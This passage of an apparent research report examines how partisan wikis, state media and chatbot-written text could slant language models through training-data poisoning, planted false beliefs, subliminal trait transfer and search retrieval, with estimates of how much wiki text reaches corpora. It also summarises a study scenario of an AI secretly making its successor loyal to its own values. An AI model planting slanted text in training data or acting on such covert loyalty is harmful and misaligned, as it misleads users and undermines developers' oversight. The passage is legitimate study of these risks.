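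$$\Delta(\epsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity of poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of clean model}}-1\approx C\epsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ determines how fast the damage shrinks as the amount of poisoned text falls. Cutting that text to a tenth reduces the damage to a hundredth if $a=2$, but only to about a third if $a=\tfrac12$.

Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. Training on clean text brings the weights to a minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Poison moves the weights a distance proportional to $\epsilon$, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that this must happen whenever the mathematics is smooth, but their runs gave exponents that were not whole numbers, so one of the assumptions must fail.

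They blame rare, extreme examples, which carry much of the useful information in some kinds of data. To show how this works, they solve a simplified problem in which a learner estimates many separate quantities, and each example concerns only one of them. The learner limits the influence of extreme examples to a cap, $\tau$. Raising the cap preserves more information but also gives the poison more pull. A number $q$ describes how quickly extreme examples become rare. When there are only a few clean examples for each quantity, the damage is

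$$\Delta\approx K\tau^{-q}+C\epsilon\tau^{2}$$

The first term is the information lost to the cap, and the second is the effect of the poisoned examples. The best cap makes the two terms about equal. This happens when $\tau$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{-1/(q+2)}$, and the damage is then proportional to $\epsilon^{q/(q+2)}$. When clean examples are plentiful, the same kind of balancing makes the damage proportional to $\epsilon^{2-2/q}$.

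For $q=2$, the exponent is ½ where clean data is scarce and 1 where it is plentiful, so cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth in the scarce case and to a hundredth in the plentiful one. In the scarce case, a single poisoned example can overwhelm the few clean ones about the same quantity, so a lower poison rate affects fewer quantities but doesn't reduce the harm to each. In the plentiful case, every quantity gets some poison, and the clean examples dilute it. The scarce case is more fragile unless extreme examples are very common ($q$ below about 1.24).

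If subjects in a corpus behave like those quantities, adding more text on other matters would do little to offset a few slanted pages about the treaty. But this is an analogy, since the exact results apply to the simplified problem, and Halder and colleagues present the link to language models as a hypothesis. They also used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies, and they warn that the pattern may not hold at very low rates.

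### Political text

No published experiment appears to have trained a model from scratch on measured amounts of slanted political text and then tested the finished assistant. The closest is in *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026). They chose Llama 2 13B, an existing model that had seen relatively little Chinese, and continued pretraining separate copies of it on different sets of Chinese documents. The first set was news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, the second was unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the first by topic and date, and the third was a random selection of other Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned the models in English and asked them in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions.

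After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or random pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. The scripted and unscripted news covered the same events, so comparing their effects is the closest thing available to a test of framing. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the one trained on random pages said that it is. The model trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news rejected the term "autocracy" and cited the "people's democracy".

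So a political slant can survive fine-tuning, at least under these conditions. The fine-tuning was in English and the questions were in Chinese, which may have helped the slant survive. On the project's website, Waight and colleagues report that the effect also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

Like the figure of 250, the figure of 6,400 articles is not a general threshold. The articles were added in one block at the end of pretraining rather than scattered among trillions of tokens, and the model's earlier training included little Chinese text to offset them. Waight and colleagues call the method an imperfect approximation of changing the original training data. The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, so even a slight change of tone could count.

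The study's search of the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, found that 1.64% of documents shared long passages with scripted articles or with news from a Communist Party study app. This overall share can be misleading, because the figure ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had been laundered through copies elsewhere.

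Commercial chatbots behave as one would expect if such text had influenced them. In a blind comparison, nine people judged a chatbot's Chinese answer more favourable to China than its English answer 75.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because Chinese text free of official influence might also favour China more than English text does.

The matching documents numbered 3.1 million, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Few partisan wikis could approach that volume. Grokipedia exceeds it, but its articles are in English, so they are mixed with far more text from other sources.

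## How models learn from quoted, labelled and machine-written text

In most of the poisoning experiments, the training text stated its slant directly. A chatbot quotation on a partisan wiki is machine-written and attributed, and the text around it often criticizes or praises AI. Any of these features could change what a model learns from the quotation.

The effect may also depend on why the wiki quotes the chatbot. Conservapedia quotes ChatGPT's paragraph on Donald Trump's impeachments to mock it as biased, while the imaginary treaty editor quotes an answer as an authority. Nobody appears to have measured how training on either kind of page affects a model, so any prediction is an inference from experiments with other text.

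### "ChatGPT says X" and plain "X"

For a text made up of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, pretraining adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The model therefore learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Training on "The treaty was a betrayal" raises the probability it gives "betrayal" after "The treaty was a". Training on "ChatGPT says the treaty was a betrayal" does the same after "ChatGPT says the treaty was a". A real model uses the same weights for both sentences, so a change that raises one probability will often raise the other. An ideal learner could keep the two sentences apart and draw a conclusion only about ChatGPT from the second.

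The attribution probably matters less as a quotation gets longer. By the third paragraph of a quoted answer, a model can predict the next word much better from the first two paragraphs than from the words "ChatGPT says" at the top.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes that developers rewrite contested training text as statements about who said what, so that a model could learn from the text without an incentive to imitate it. They would do this systematically across the training data, whereas a wiki's attributions are scattered among pages that have none.

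### Labels that call a text false

A warning that a document is false should protect a model better than a neutral attribution. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested such warnings in *Believe It or Not*, using Llama 3.3 70B, a model already tuned as an assistant. To plant each false claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents about it, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from the plausible (a golfer turned down a rival tour) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

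They then put a warning at the top of every synthetic document, stating that somebody had inserted it to make language models believe something false. This weakened the model's belief only in the absurd claims. A longer warning that identified the false parts worked no better on the plausible ones. Yet the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found much the same with a model of 8 billion parameters, building on work by Mayne and colleagues, who call the effect "negation neglect". One of their sets of documents describes the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, with strongly worded denials before and after the text. Across four sets of documents with such denials, the trained models treated the claims as false only about 9% of the time, compared with an average of about 15%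 without denials, so the denials gave no visible protection. Penman suggests that the denials may fail because they are so short compared with the documents.

Conservapedia's mockery of the Trump paragraph is a weaker warning than any of these, and the treaty editor gives none. The editors who mock the paragraph object to its emphasis, not its accuracy, so a model would probably learn it much as if it stood alone. Their disapproval might not prevent this. Penman reports that when Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden, it adopted the behaviour nearly as often as a model trained without the labels.

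One format did protect the model from adopting false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations that opened with instructions listing the claims, calling them false and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they later questioned the model without those instructions, it no longer treated the claims as true. They think it had learned to play a part. The same instructions worked less well at the top of ordinary documents.

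A leading question may work a little like those instructions. Conservapedia prints the request, which asked for an article on Joe Biden in the site's own style, and this explains the reply's slant. A later model trained on both the request and the reply might learn mainly how chatbots respond to such requests. The treaty editor left out her question, so a model would have only the answer to learn from. Claude's confusion about Jones Foods fits this explanation, because the transcripts no longer included the instructions that explained the fiction. Still, a wiki page is closer to a document than to a chat, so even Conservapedia's printed request might only partly protect a model from learning the slant.

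All these experiments introduced the claims after pretraining, often through thousands of documents about a single claim. Labels might work better or worse when they appear among trillions of other tokens during pretraining.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model might also learn from experience which sources are reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with a model of 2.8 billion parameters and facts about 4,000 famous people:

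1. They replaced most of the names with random aliases and trained the model on questions and answers about the people behind them.
2. They mixed in statements that linked an alias to a name, for example that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which served as the names of two sources. One source's statements always agreed with the answers, and the other's never did.
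3. They trained the model on new statements from both sources about other people, this time without any questions and answers.
4. They asked about those people. The model answered better when the statement had come from the source that was reliable before.

Nothing in the third step rewarded the model for treating the sources differently, but the earlier training had changed how much it learned from each. The effect was small and was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. The researchers could not explain why, on one test, statements from a source new to the model did better than those from the reliable source.

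The words "ChatGPT says" could work like one of those strings. If the text that follows them usually agrees with the rest of the corpus, a model might learn more readily from ChatGPT quotations, including the treaty editor's slanted one. If people mostly quote ChatGPT's blunders, the model might learn less from such quotations. Conservapedia's mockery would contribute to this only if other text contradicted the paragraph it quotes, but other text confirms that Trump was impeached twice.

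Slocum and colleagues used more realistic false documents and rewrote them to credit the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. The model accepted the claims about equally often in each case, so a chatbot's name might add little authority during training, even if it impresses human readers.

Models weigh sources when they read conflicting claims in a prompt. Those tested in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) favoured more reputable sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that most of the models tested favoured left-leaning and centrist news outlets by name, even when those names appeared on right-leaning stories. These preferences matter more for retrieval than for training.

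### Keeping the web address

Developers usually train models on the text of web pages without the URLs. A model can then recognise a partisan wiki only from its content and style, and cannot easily learn that one site is less reliable than another.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the effect of a source label by training small models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text described people whose details appeared 100 times, and the rest was junk about 100 million people who rarely appeared more than once. The junk reduced the amount a model learned about the repeated people by a factor of up to 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the reduction was only twofold, even though the models were given no explanation of the token.

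Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia passage. But text in their experiment was useful because its facts recurred, not because they were true. By that standard, a partisan wiki whose claims many other sites copy would look like a good source.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on real web pages, putting each page's domain name in front of its text for the first 90% of training and leaving the names out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on standard tests after 160 billion tokens as an ordinary one did after 240 billion. Scrambled names that gave no clue to what a site was also worked. Gao and colleagues conclude that the names help mainly by grouping pages from the same source.

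The labels also gave users some control over the model. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic output less likely. On one test of common sense, the model scored 7.3 percentage points higher with the address of a trivia site than with the address of the forum 4chan. A model trained this way might tie some of a wiki's slant to the wiki's address and show less of it elsewhere, though nobody has tested this. The address would identify only the wiki, so Conservapedia's own opinions and the ChatGPT paragraph it rejects on the same page would have the same label.

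In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels helped with long prompts but made results worse when the prompt was too short to show what kind of text it came from. A student's one-line question about the treaty could be too short in this way.

### Training on machine-written text

Models may also deteriorate when they train on the output of other models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues popularised the term "model collapse" for this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

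Chance alone can make rare content disappear. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers about the treaty mention what the villages gained, and that its successor learns about the subject from only 200 of those answers. The chance that none of them mentions the gains is

$$(1-0.01)^{200}\approx0.13$$

or 13%. Once that has happened, later generations cannot recover the fact from machine-written text alone.

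Human text prevents much of the damage. Shumailov and colleagues saw far less deterioration when they kept a tenth of the original data in every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), kept all the earlier data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple statistical problem that they solved exactly, replacing the old data each time makes the error after $n$ generations $n$ times as large as after one. If the data accumulates instead, the error grows only by a factor of

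$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, so developers can still use pages from before ChatGPT. A few chatbot quotations on wikis are very unlikely to cause model collapse.

A political slant can grow even without collapse. In *Bias Amplification* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own continuations of American political news. Its output drifted to the right over the generations, even when they took steps that prevented collapse. Larger models might drift differently or not at all.

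A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the share of machine-written text. Let $h$ be the average slant of human text on a subject and $m$ the share of text on it that comes from models. Suppose that each model's output is $a$ times as slanted as its training text. The slant of the training text then changes from one generation to the next according to

$$s_{t+1}=(1-m)h+m\,a\,s_t$$

and, as long as $ma<1$, it settles at

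$$s^*=\frac{(1-m)\,h}{1-ma}$$

If each model exaggerates the slant of its training text by a fifth ($a=1.2$), a machine-written share of 1% raises the final slant by only 0.2%, and a share of 30% raises it by 9%. Above a share of 83%, the slant keeps growing with each new model. Few broad subjects would come close to that share, but an obscure one might if a chatbot-written encyclopedia supplied most of the text on it.

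The calculation treats machine text as a neutral sample of what models write, but wiki quotations are not neutral samples. The treaty editor slanted the answer with her question, so her page would pass on more of her own bias than the model's. The Trump paragraph is closer to real feedback between models. If ChatGPT does have a liberal tendency, Conservapedia's editors helped to spread it by choosing an example of it.

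### Hidden signals between related models

Machine-written text can also carry a model's traits in a form that readers cannot see. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the method. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student sometimes shows a preference for cats, although none of the fine-tuning text mentions them.

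Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights, $\theta_0$. Suppose that a small change $\delta$ to those weights made the teacher like cats, and that the matrix $J$ describes how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\delta$. If the student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Comparing the direction of that step with the teacher's change gives

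$$\delta\cdot(\eta J^{\top}J\delta)=\eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even when the prompts are unrelated to cats. If the student starts with different weights, its $J$ is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Experiments mostly support this condition. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for three animals did not transfer between the OLMo and Qwen model families in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that had learned to count letters. Its answers to unrelated questions improved letter counting in another copy of the same model, but not in a model from another family.

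However, the condition does not always hold. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of student models on number sequences. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student, whose numbers came from a teacher without the preference. For those runs only, the last column gives the typical rise in the probability of naming the animal.

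| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models therefore occurred but was usually weak. It was more consistent when the student could learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but a wiki page contains only the words the chatbot produced. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. Prose is more like a wiki quotation than numbers are, but its meaning can hint at the preference.

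A hidden signal in either wiki quotation is probably too weak to matter. Each contains only a few hundred words from ChatGPT, mixed with text by other writers, and most models trained on them would be unrelated to ChatGPT. Grokipedia is a more likely source of such a signal because Grok wrote millions of its articles. If xAI trained a later Grok on them, starting from the same base model, it might pick up some of the earlier Grok's traits that the articles don't state. No experiment has shown this for political views or for an encyclopedia.

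### Text about AI

Pages that discuss chatbots also describe the role a later model will play. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether such descriptions change a model's behaviour. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the third, they added synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved badly, and for the fourth, synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

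They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, the assistant was designing its successor and could secretly make the successor loyal to the assistant's own values. The table shows the share of situations in which each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
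|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Some of the difference survived fine-tuning. In situations like those in the documents, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories of good behaviour. After fine-tuning, even the model trained on documents about bad behaviour behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

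If the same process works for political views, attributing a quotation to a chatbot could make it more influential. "ChatGPT says the treaty was a betrayal" describes how an AI assistant answers a question about the treaty, and fine-tuning later teaches the model to act as an AI assistant. The treaty editor's heading, which claims that even artificial intelligence admits the betrayal, would strengthen the association between AI assistants and that answer.

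Mockery could have the same effect. Conservapedia's editors write that many ChatGPT answers turn liberal after a factual opening. A model trained on that claim might learn that AI assistants write this way and then do so itself, which would slightly increase the bias the editors complain about.

That differs greatly from what Tice and colleagues measured. They asked about matters like deception and power-seeking, not politics, and used about 5.5 billion tokens of added text for each model. The documents about badly behaved AI raised the base model's rate by only six percentage points, and only in situations like those the documents described. One wiki's comments on ChatGPT would be far too few to have a measurable effect by themselves. But people have also argued for years in newspapers, on blogs and on social media about whether chatbots are "woke", and a model trained on the web would learn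 from all of that commentary together.

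## Chatbots that look up partisan wikis while answering

A partisan wiki can influence a chatbot's answers without being in any training data if the chatbot looks up the wiki's pages while answering, and a single page can be enough to shape the reply. Chatbots have cited Grokipedia this way hundreds of thousands of times, so this kind of retrieval is far better documented than any effect of a wiki on training.

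### From question to citation

OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes most of the process:

1. ChatGPT decides whether to search. It may do so by itself when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also request a search.
2. It usually rewrites the question as one or more short queries and sends them to a search provider. In OpenAI's example, a question about the latest cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein, becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025".
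3. It checks the results and may send narrower queries.
4. It adds text from some of the pages to the model's prompt, next to the question.
5. The model writes an answer, often with links to the pages.

The second step can introduce a slant before the chatbot retrieves any pages. If a student asks why the border treaty was a betrayal, the query may include the word "betrayal", which favours the nationalist wiki. ChatGPT can also use saved information about a user when it writes the query. If a vegan asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones. If it used political interests the same way, two people could ask the same question and get answers from different sites, though no test of this was found.

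For a model with weights $\theta$, the probability of an answer is

$$p_\theta(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})$$

without a search, and

$$p_\theta(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, pages})$$

with one. Retrieval adds the pages to the right of the bar and leaves $\theta$ alone, whereas training changes $\theta$.

A chatbot that searches the web can quote a page accurately without having trained on it, because the page's words are in its prompt. OpenAI lets sites set separate rules for its search and training crawlers, so ChatGPT may cite a wiki that has refused training, and a model may have trained on a wiki that ChatGPT's search answers leave out. A citation is therefore evidence about what the search found, but not about whether the model trained on the wiki.

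Many answers involve no search. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reported that most answers to logged-out users of free ChatGPT were produced without one. Any slant in those answers comes from the weights or the prompt, and there are no citations to count. In a Lawfare discussion in August 2026, DiResta asked whether text like Grokipedia's was entering training data or search data. Researchers can use citation counts to answer only the part about search data.

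### Grokipedia in chatbot answers

In January 2026 the Guardian tested GPT-5.2, then a new model in ChatGPT. The model cited Grokipedia nine times in response to just over a dozen questions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* mentions two of the subjects. One was the Iranian government's ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell, and the other was the historian Richard Evans, who gave expert evidence in a libel trial involving the Holocaust denier David Irving. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when asked about media bias against Donald Trump, a subject that many other pages cover.

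OpenAI told the Guardian that the model searches a broad range of sources and viewpoints, and that it applies filters against links associated with severe harms. These filters might block a bomb-making manual, but there is little reason to expect them to block a slanted encyclopedia.

These citations almost certainly came from searches, because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about six weeks after Grokipedia's launch, which left very little time to crawl the site, filter it and train on it. Training isn't completely ruled out, since OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the model's data only in broad categories such as publicly available information on the internet.

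heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* gives a different account of the same tests, in which ChatGPT used Grokipedia's content without listing it as a source. The other reports describe citations, so this may be a misunderstanding. If it did happen, the counts below are too low, because they include only answers that name the site.

A dozen questions chosen by journalists can't show how common the citations were. The Verge got a much larger count from Ahrefs, a company that sells data on search engines, and beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes the figures. Ahrefs ran 13.6 million prompts through ChatGPT and found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 of the answers (1.9%) and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million (about 21%). The Grokipedia citations were spread across roughly 95,000 articles, an average of fewer than three answers per article.

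Other chatbots cited it much less. Storyboard18 reports that Ahrefs counted about 8,600 answers citing it from Google's Gemini, 7,700 from Microsoft's Copilot, 567 from AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) and two from the search engine Perplexity. These are raw counts rather than rates, and the number of prompts may have differed between products.

Storyboard18 also reports an estimate from the marketing firm Profound that Grokipedia accounted for 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Profound measured the share of citations, while Ahrefs' 1.9% is a share of answers, but this difference doesn't fully explain the gap. Even if every answer had ten citations, Ahrefs' figure would imply that about 0.19% of citations were to Grokipedia, roughly ten to twenty times Profound's estimate. The two companies probably used different mixes of questions. An obscure factual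 question is much more likely to lead to Grokipedia than a request for a recipe, so no single rate describes ChatGPT as a whole.

Law (2026) reported in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* that, by March 2026, Ahrefs had counted 24.9 million citations of Wikipedia and 356,200 of Grokipedia across several AI systems. Wikipedia's lead was 70 to 1, compared with 11 to 1 in the ChatGPT answers. The wider gap doesn't by itself mean that Grokipedia had lost ground, because most of Wikipedia's citations came from AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google's conversational search), and AI Overviews rarely cited Grokipedia.

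Law also estimated that Wikipedia got 1,615 times as many visits from search engines as Grokipedia. Per search visit, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. A wiki with few human readers can evidently reach people through chatbots.

The counts don't measure how much slant came with the citations. An executive at the analytics firm BrightEdge told The Verge that ChatGPT and AI Overviews used Grokipedia mostly for "non-sensitive queries" such as definitions. Koch and Posztos found a marked slant in Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians but almost none on average across all the biographies they matched. Most of the 356,200 citations therefore probably passed on little or no political slant. Finding the exceptions would require comparing the answers with the cited passages, and no published study found so far has done this.

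### A fall in Google, then in ChatGPT

Grokipedia lost much of its visibility in Google's search results in late January and early February 2026. Peec AI, a company that tracks how often chatbots mention brands, reports that ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews began citing Grokipedia less at the same time. Google's ranking has no effect on the weights of a finished model, so the simultaneous drop is good evidence that the citations came from retrieval. Peec AI believes that ChatGPT relies heavily on Google's results.

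ChatGPT's choice of sources can also change when Google's rankings don't. Crowe (2026) reports in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by as much as 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. The drop in February could therefore have been partly a coincidence, if OpenAI changed its own system in the same weeks.

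Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) described further falls in April, and an August update reported that they were continuing. Stan Ventures, a search-marketing agency, put Grokipedia's monthly visits from search at 1.16 million in February and under 210,000 by April. No later total for its chatbot citations has turned up, and Koch and Posztos were still using the March figure in November. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), a regularly updated ranking, listed Reddit, Wikipedia, Amazon, Forbes and Business Insider as the top five sites.

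The figure of 356,200 therefore comes from near Grokipedia's peak. Looking up a page also doesn't guarantee current information. DiResta and Robertson warn that chatbots could have spread outdated statements because Grokipedia's editing had halted. A chatbot that looked up SpaceX there in July would have found nothing about the company's stock-market listing in June.

### Two tests of Russian propaganda

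The Pravda network's websites have received more attention than any wiki, and some of their pages are in Common Crawl. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues report a rate of 5% from their own test that April.

The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots: ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. To allow for chance and location, they asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Each prompt asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources with links. They checked by hand whether each answer supported the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

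Only 21 answers supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers, or 8%, and the rate depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's report | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on obscure claims | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (13%) |
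| Three on well-known claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, or gaps in good coverage. News organisations have written at length about whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, so a search finds their reports. The claims that brought up Pravda sites were obscure ones about supposed biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and their details appeared only in the network's stories.

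The choice of questions can't fully explain why NewsGuard's rate was so much higher. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five questions that both tests used, the rate for those questions would have been only 13%. Alyukov and colleagues also fault NewsGuard for using prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for grouping some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation with answers that repeated it. NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, so outsiders can't recalculate the 33%. NewsGuard's report may also have helped the chatbots in the later test, because by April a search for a claim it covered could turn up an article calling the claim false.

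The 5% is also uncertain, because Alyukov and colleagues asked only 13 questions. They collected 416 answers, but three of the chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked the same question again, so a different set of 13 questions could have produced a noticeably different rate. Neither percentage applies to ordinary use, because both teams asked about known falsehoods.

A correct verdict didn't always come with a suitable warning. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, four used it to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". A chatbot could likewise decline to call the treaty a betrayal but list a partisan wiki's account as one of two respectable views.

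Data voids explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which works out to 14 of the 21 false answers, yet it never cited a Pravda site. It might have retrieved other unreliable pages, learned the claims in training or simply guessed. Alyukov and colleagues think guessing is unlikely, partly because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions. But these were yes-or-no questions, so any chatbots that guessed wrong on the same question would give the same answer.

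They also argue that if Russia had successfully "groomed" the models, Pravda citations would have appeared in answers to all types of question. This is doubtful, because planted text should work best where little else covers its subject, in training as well as in search. Citations are also a poor test of what a model learned in training. The study is good evidence that searches on neglected subjects turned up Pravda pages, but it can't show whether the network's text also changed the models' weights.

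A data void doesn't rule out manipulation either, since someone can look for a neglected subject and fill it on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network does this, because it copies and translates pro-Kremlin material on every subject, well covered or not. A partisan wiki may fill voids unintentionally, and the Guardian's results suggest that ChatGPT used Grokipedia mainly for obscure subjects.

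### When people republish the answers

Retrieved text can still end up in training data. Suppose a student asks a chatbot about the treaty, and the chatbot summarises the nationalist wiki. The student posts the summary on a blog without the link. A crawler copies the blog, and a later model trains on the wiki's account without the wiki's name attached.

As with other laundered copies, blocks on the wiki don't affect the blog. Deduplication wouldn't help much either, because it would keep ten differently worded summaries of the same article. But the chatbot may have toned down the wiki's account or mixed it with better sources, and most answers are never shared outside the chat.

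Researchers have observed parts of the route in different cases. Chatbots retrieve Grokipedia, and people publish chatbot answers, including the ChatGPT passages on Conservapedia and the shared Grok conversations that Grokipedia cites. The case of Jones Foods showed that public chatbot transcripts can enter a corpus and change a model, although those transcripts were unrelated to wikis.

Grokipedia may turn retrieved pages into new web pages on a large scale. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an article whose published text included the commands a model uses to call outside tools. Other articles blended the lives of different people, in one case a politician and a basketball player. Careless retrieval could cause that, but models also mix people up without looking anything up, so the stray commands are better evidence of retrieval. Grokipedia's articles list sources, which makes a claim's origin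 easier to trace than on a blog that lists none.

OpenAI includes information that users "provide or generate" among the sources of GPT-5.2's training data. If that covers conversations in which ChatGPT summarised a wiki, the summary could reach a later model without appearing on the public web.

No known study follows a passage from a wiki to a chatbot's answer, then to another site, into a training corpus and finally into a later model. A wiki's owner could test much of this sequence by adding a harmless but unusual phrase to an article, then allowing search crawlers and blocking training crawlers. If the phrase later appeared in a corpus, it must have come through another site or from a crawler that ignored the block. It would be harder to show that the phrase had reached the other site through a chatbot, since a person could have copied it directly from the wiki.

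## A worked estimate for two wikis

Below are rough estimates of how much of a wiki's chatbot text would probably reach a training corpus. The first is for an invented English-language wiki with 1,000 pages, each containing 300 tokens of quoted chatbot text. The second is for Grokipedia at its launch.

### A thousand quotations

| Input | Starting value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with a quotation | 1,000 | Invented |
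| Length of each quotation | 300 tokens | Invented |
| Pages crawled | 30% | Assumed |
| Crawled pages whose text is extracted | 90% | Assumed |
| Pages passing the simple rules | 28.8% | Measured, on pages with comments |
| Pages passing the quality classifier | 47.1% | Measured, on pages with comments |
| Size of the corpus | 6 trillion tokens | Assumed |

The two measured rates come from the test of Dolma 3's filters by Graf and colleagues. Their language check is left out because every page is in English. The number of pages that reach the corpus is then

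$$1{,}000\times0.30\times0.90\times0.288\times0.471\approx37$$

These pages contain about 11,000 tokens of chatbot text, which is roughly two parts in a billion of the corpus. The lowest poison rate that Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001%, about 5,500 times higher.

The gap almost disappears if the effect depends on the number of tokens rather than their share of the corpus. The smallest model in that experiment trained on about 2.6 billion tokens, so its lowest dose was 26,000 tokens. That dose moved the base model by three percentage points, which could be noise. The invented wiki supplies a little over two-fifths as much text. For the comparison to hold, all 1,000 of its pages would have to argue for the same preference. Nobody has tested whether so small a dose still works in a corpus more than 2,000 times larger.

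### Better values for the inputs

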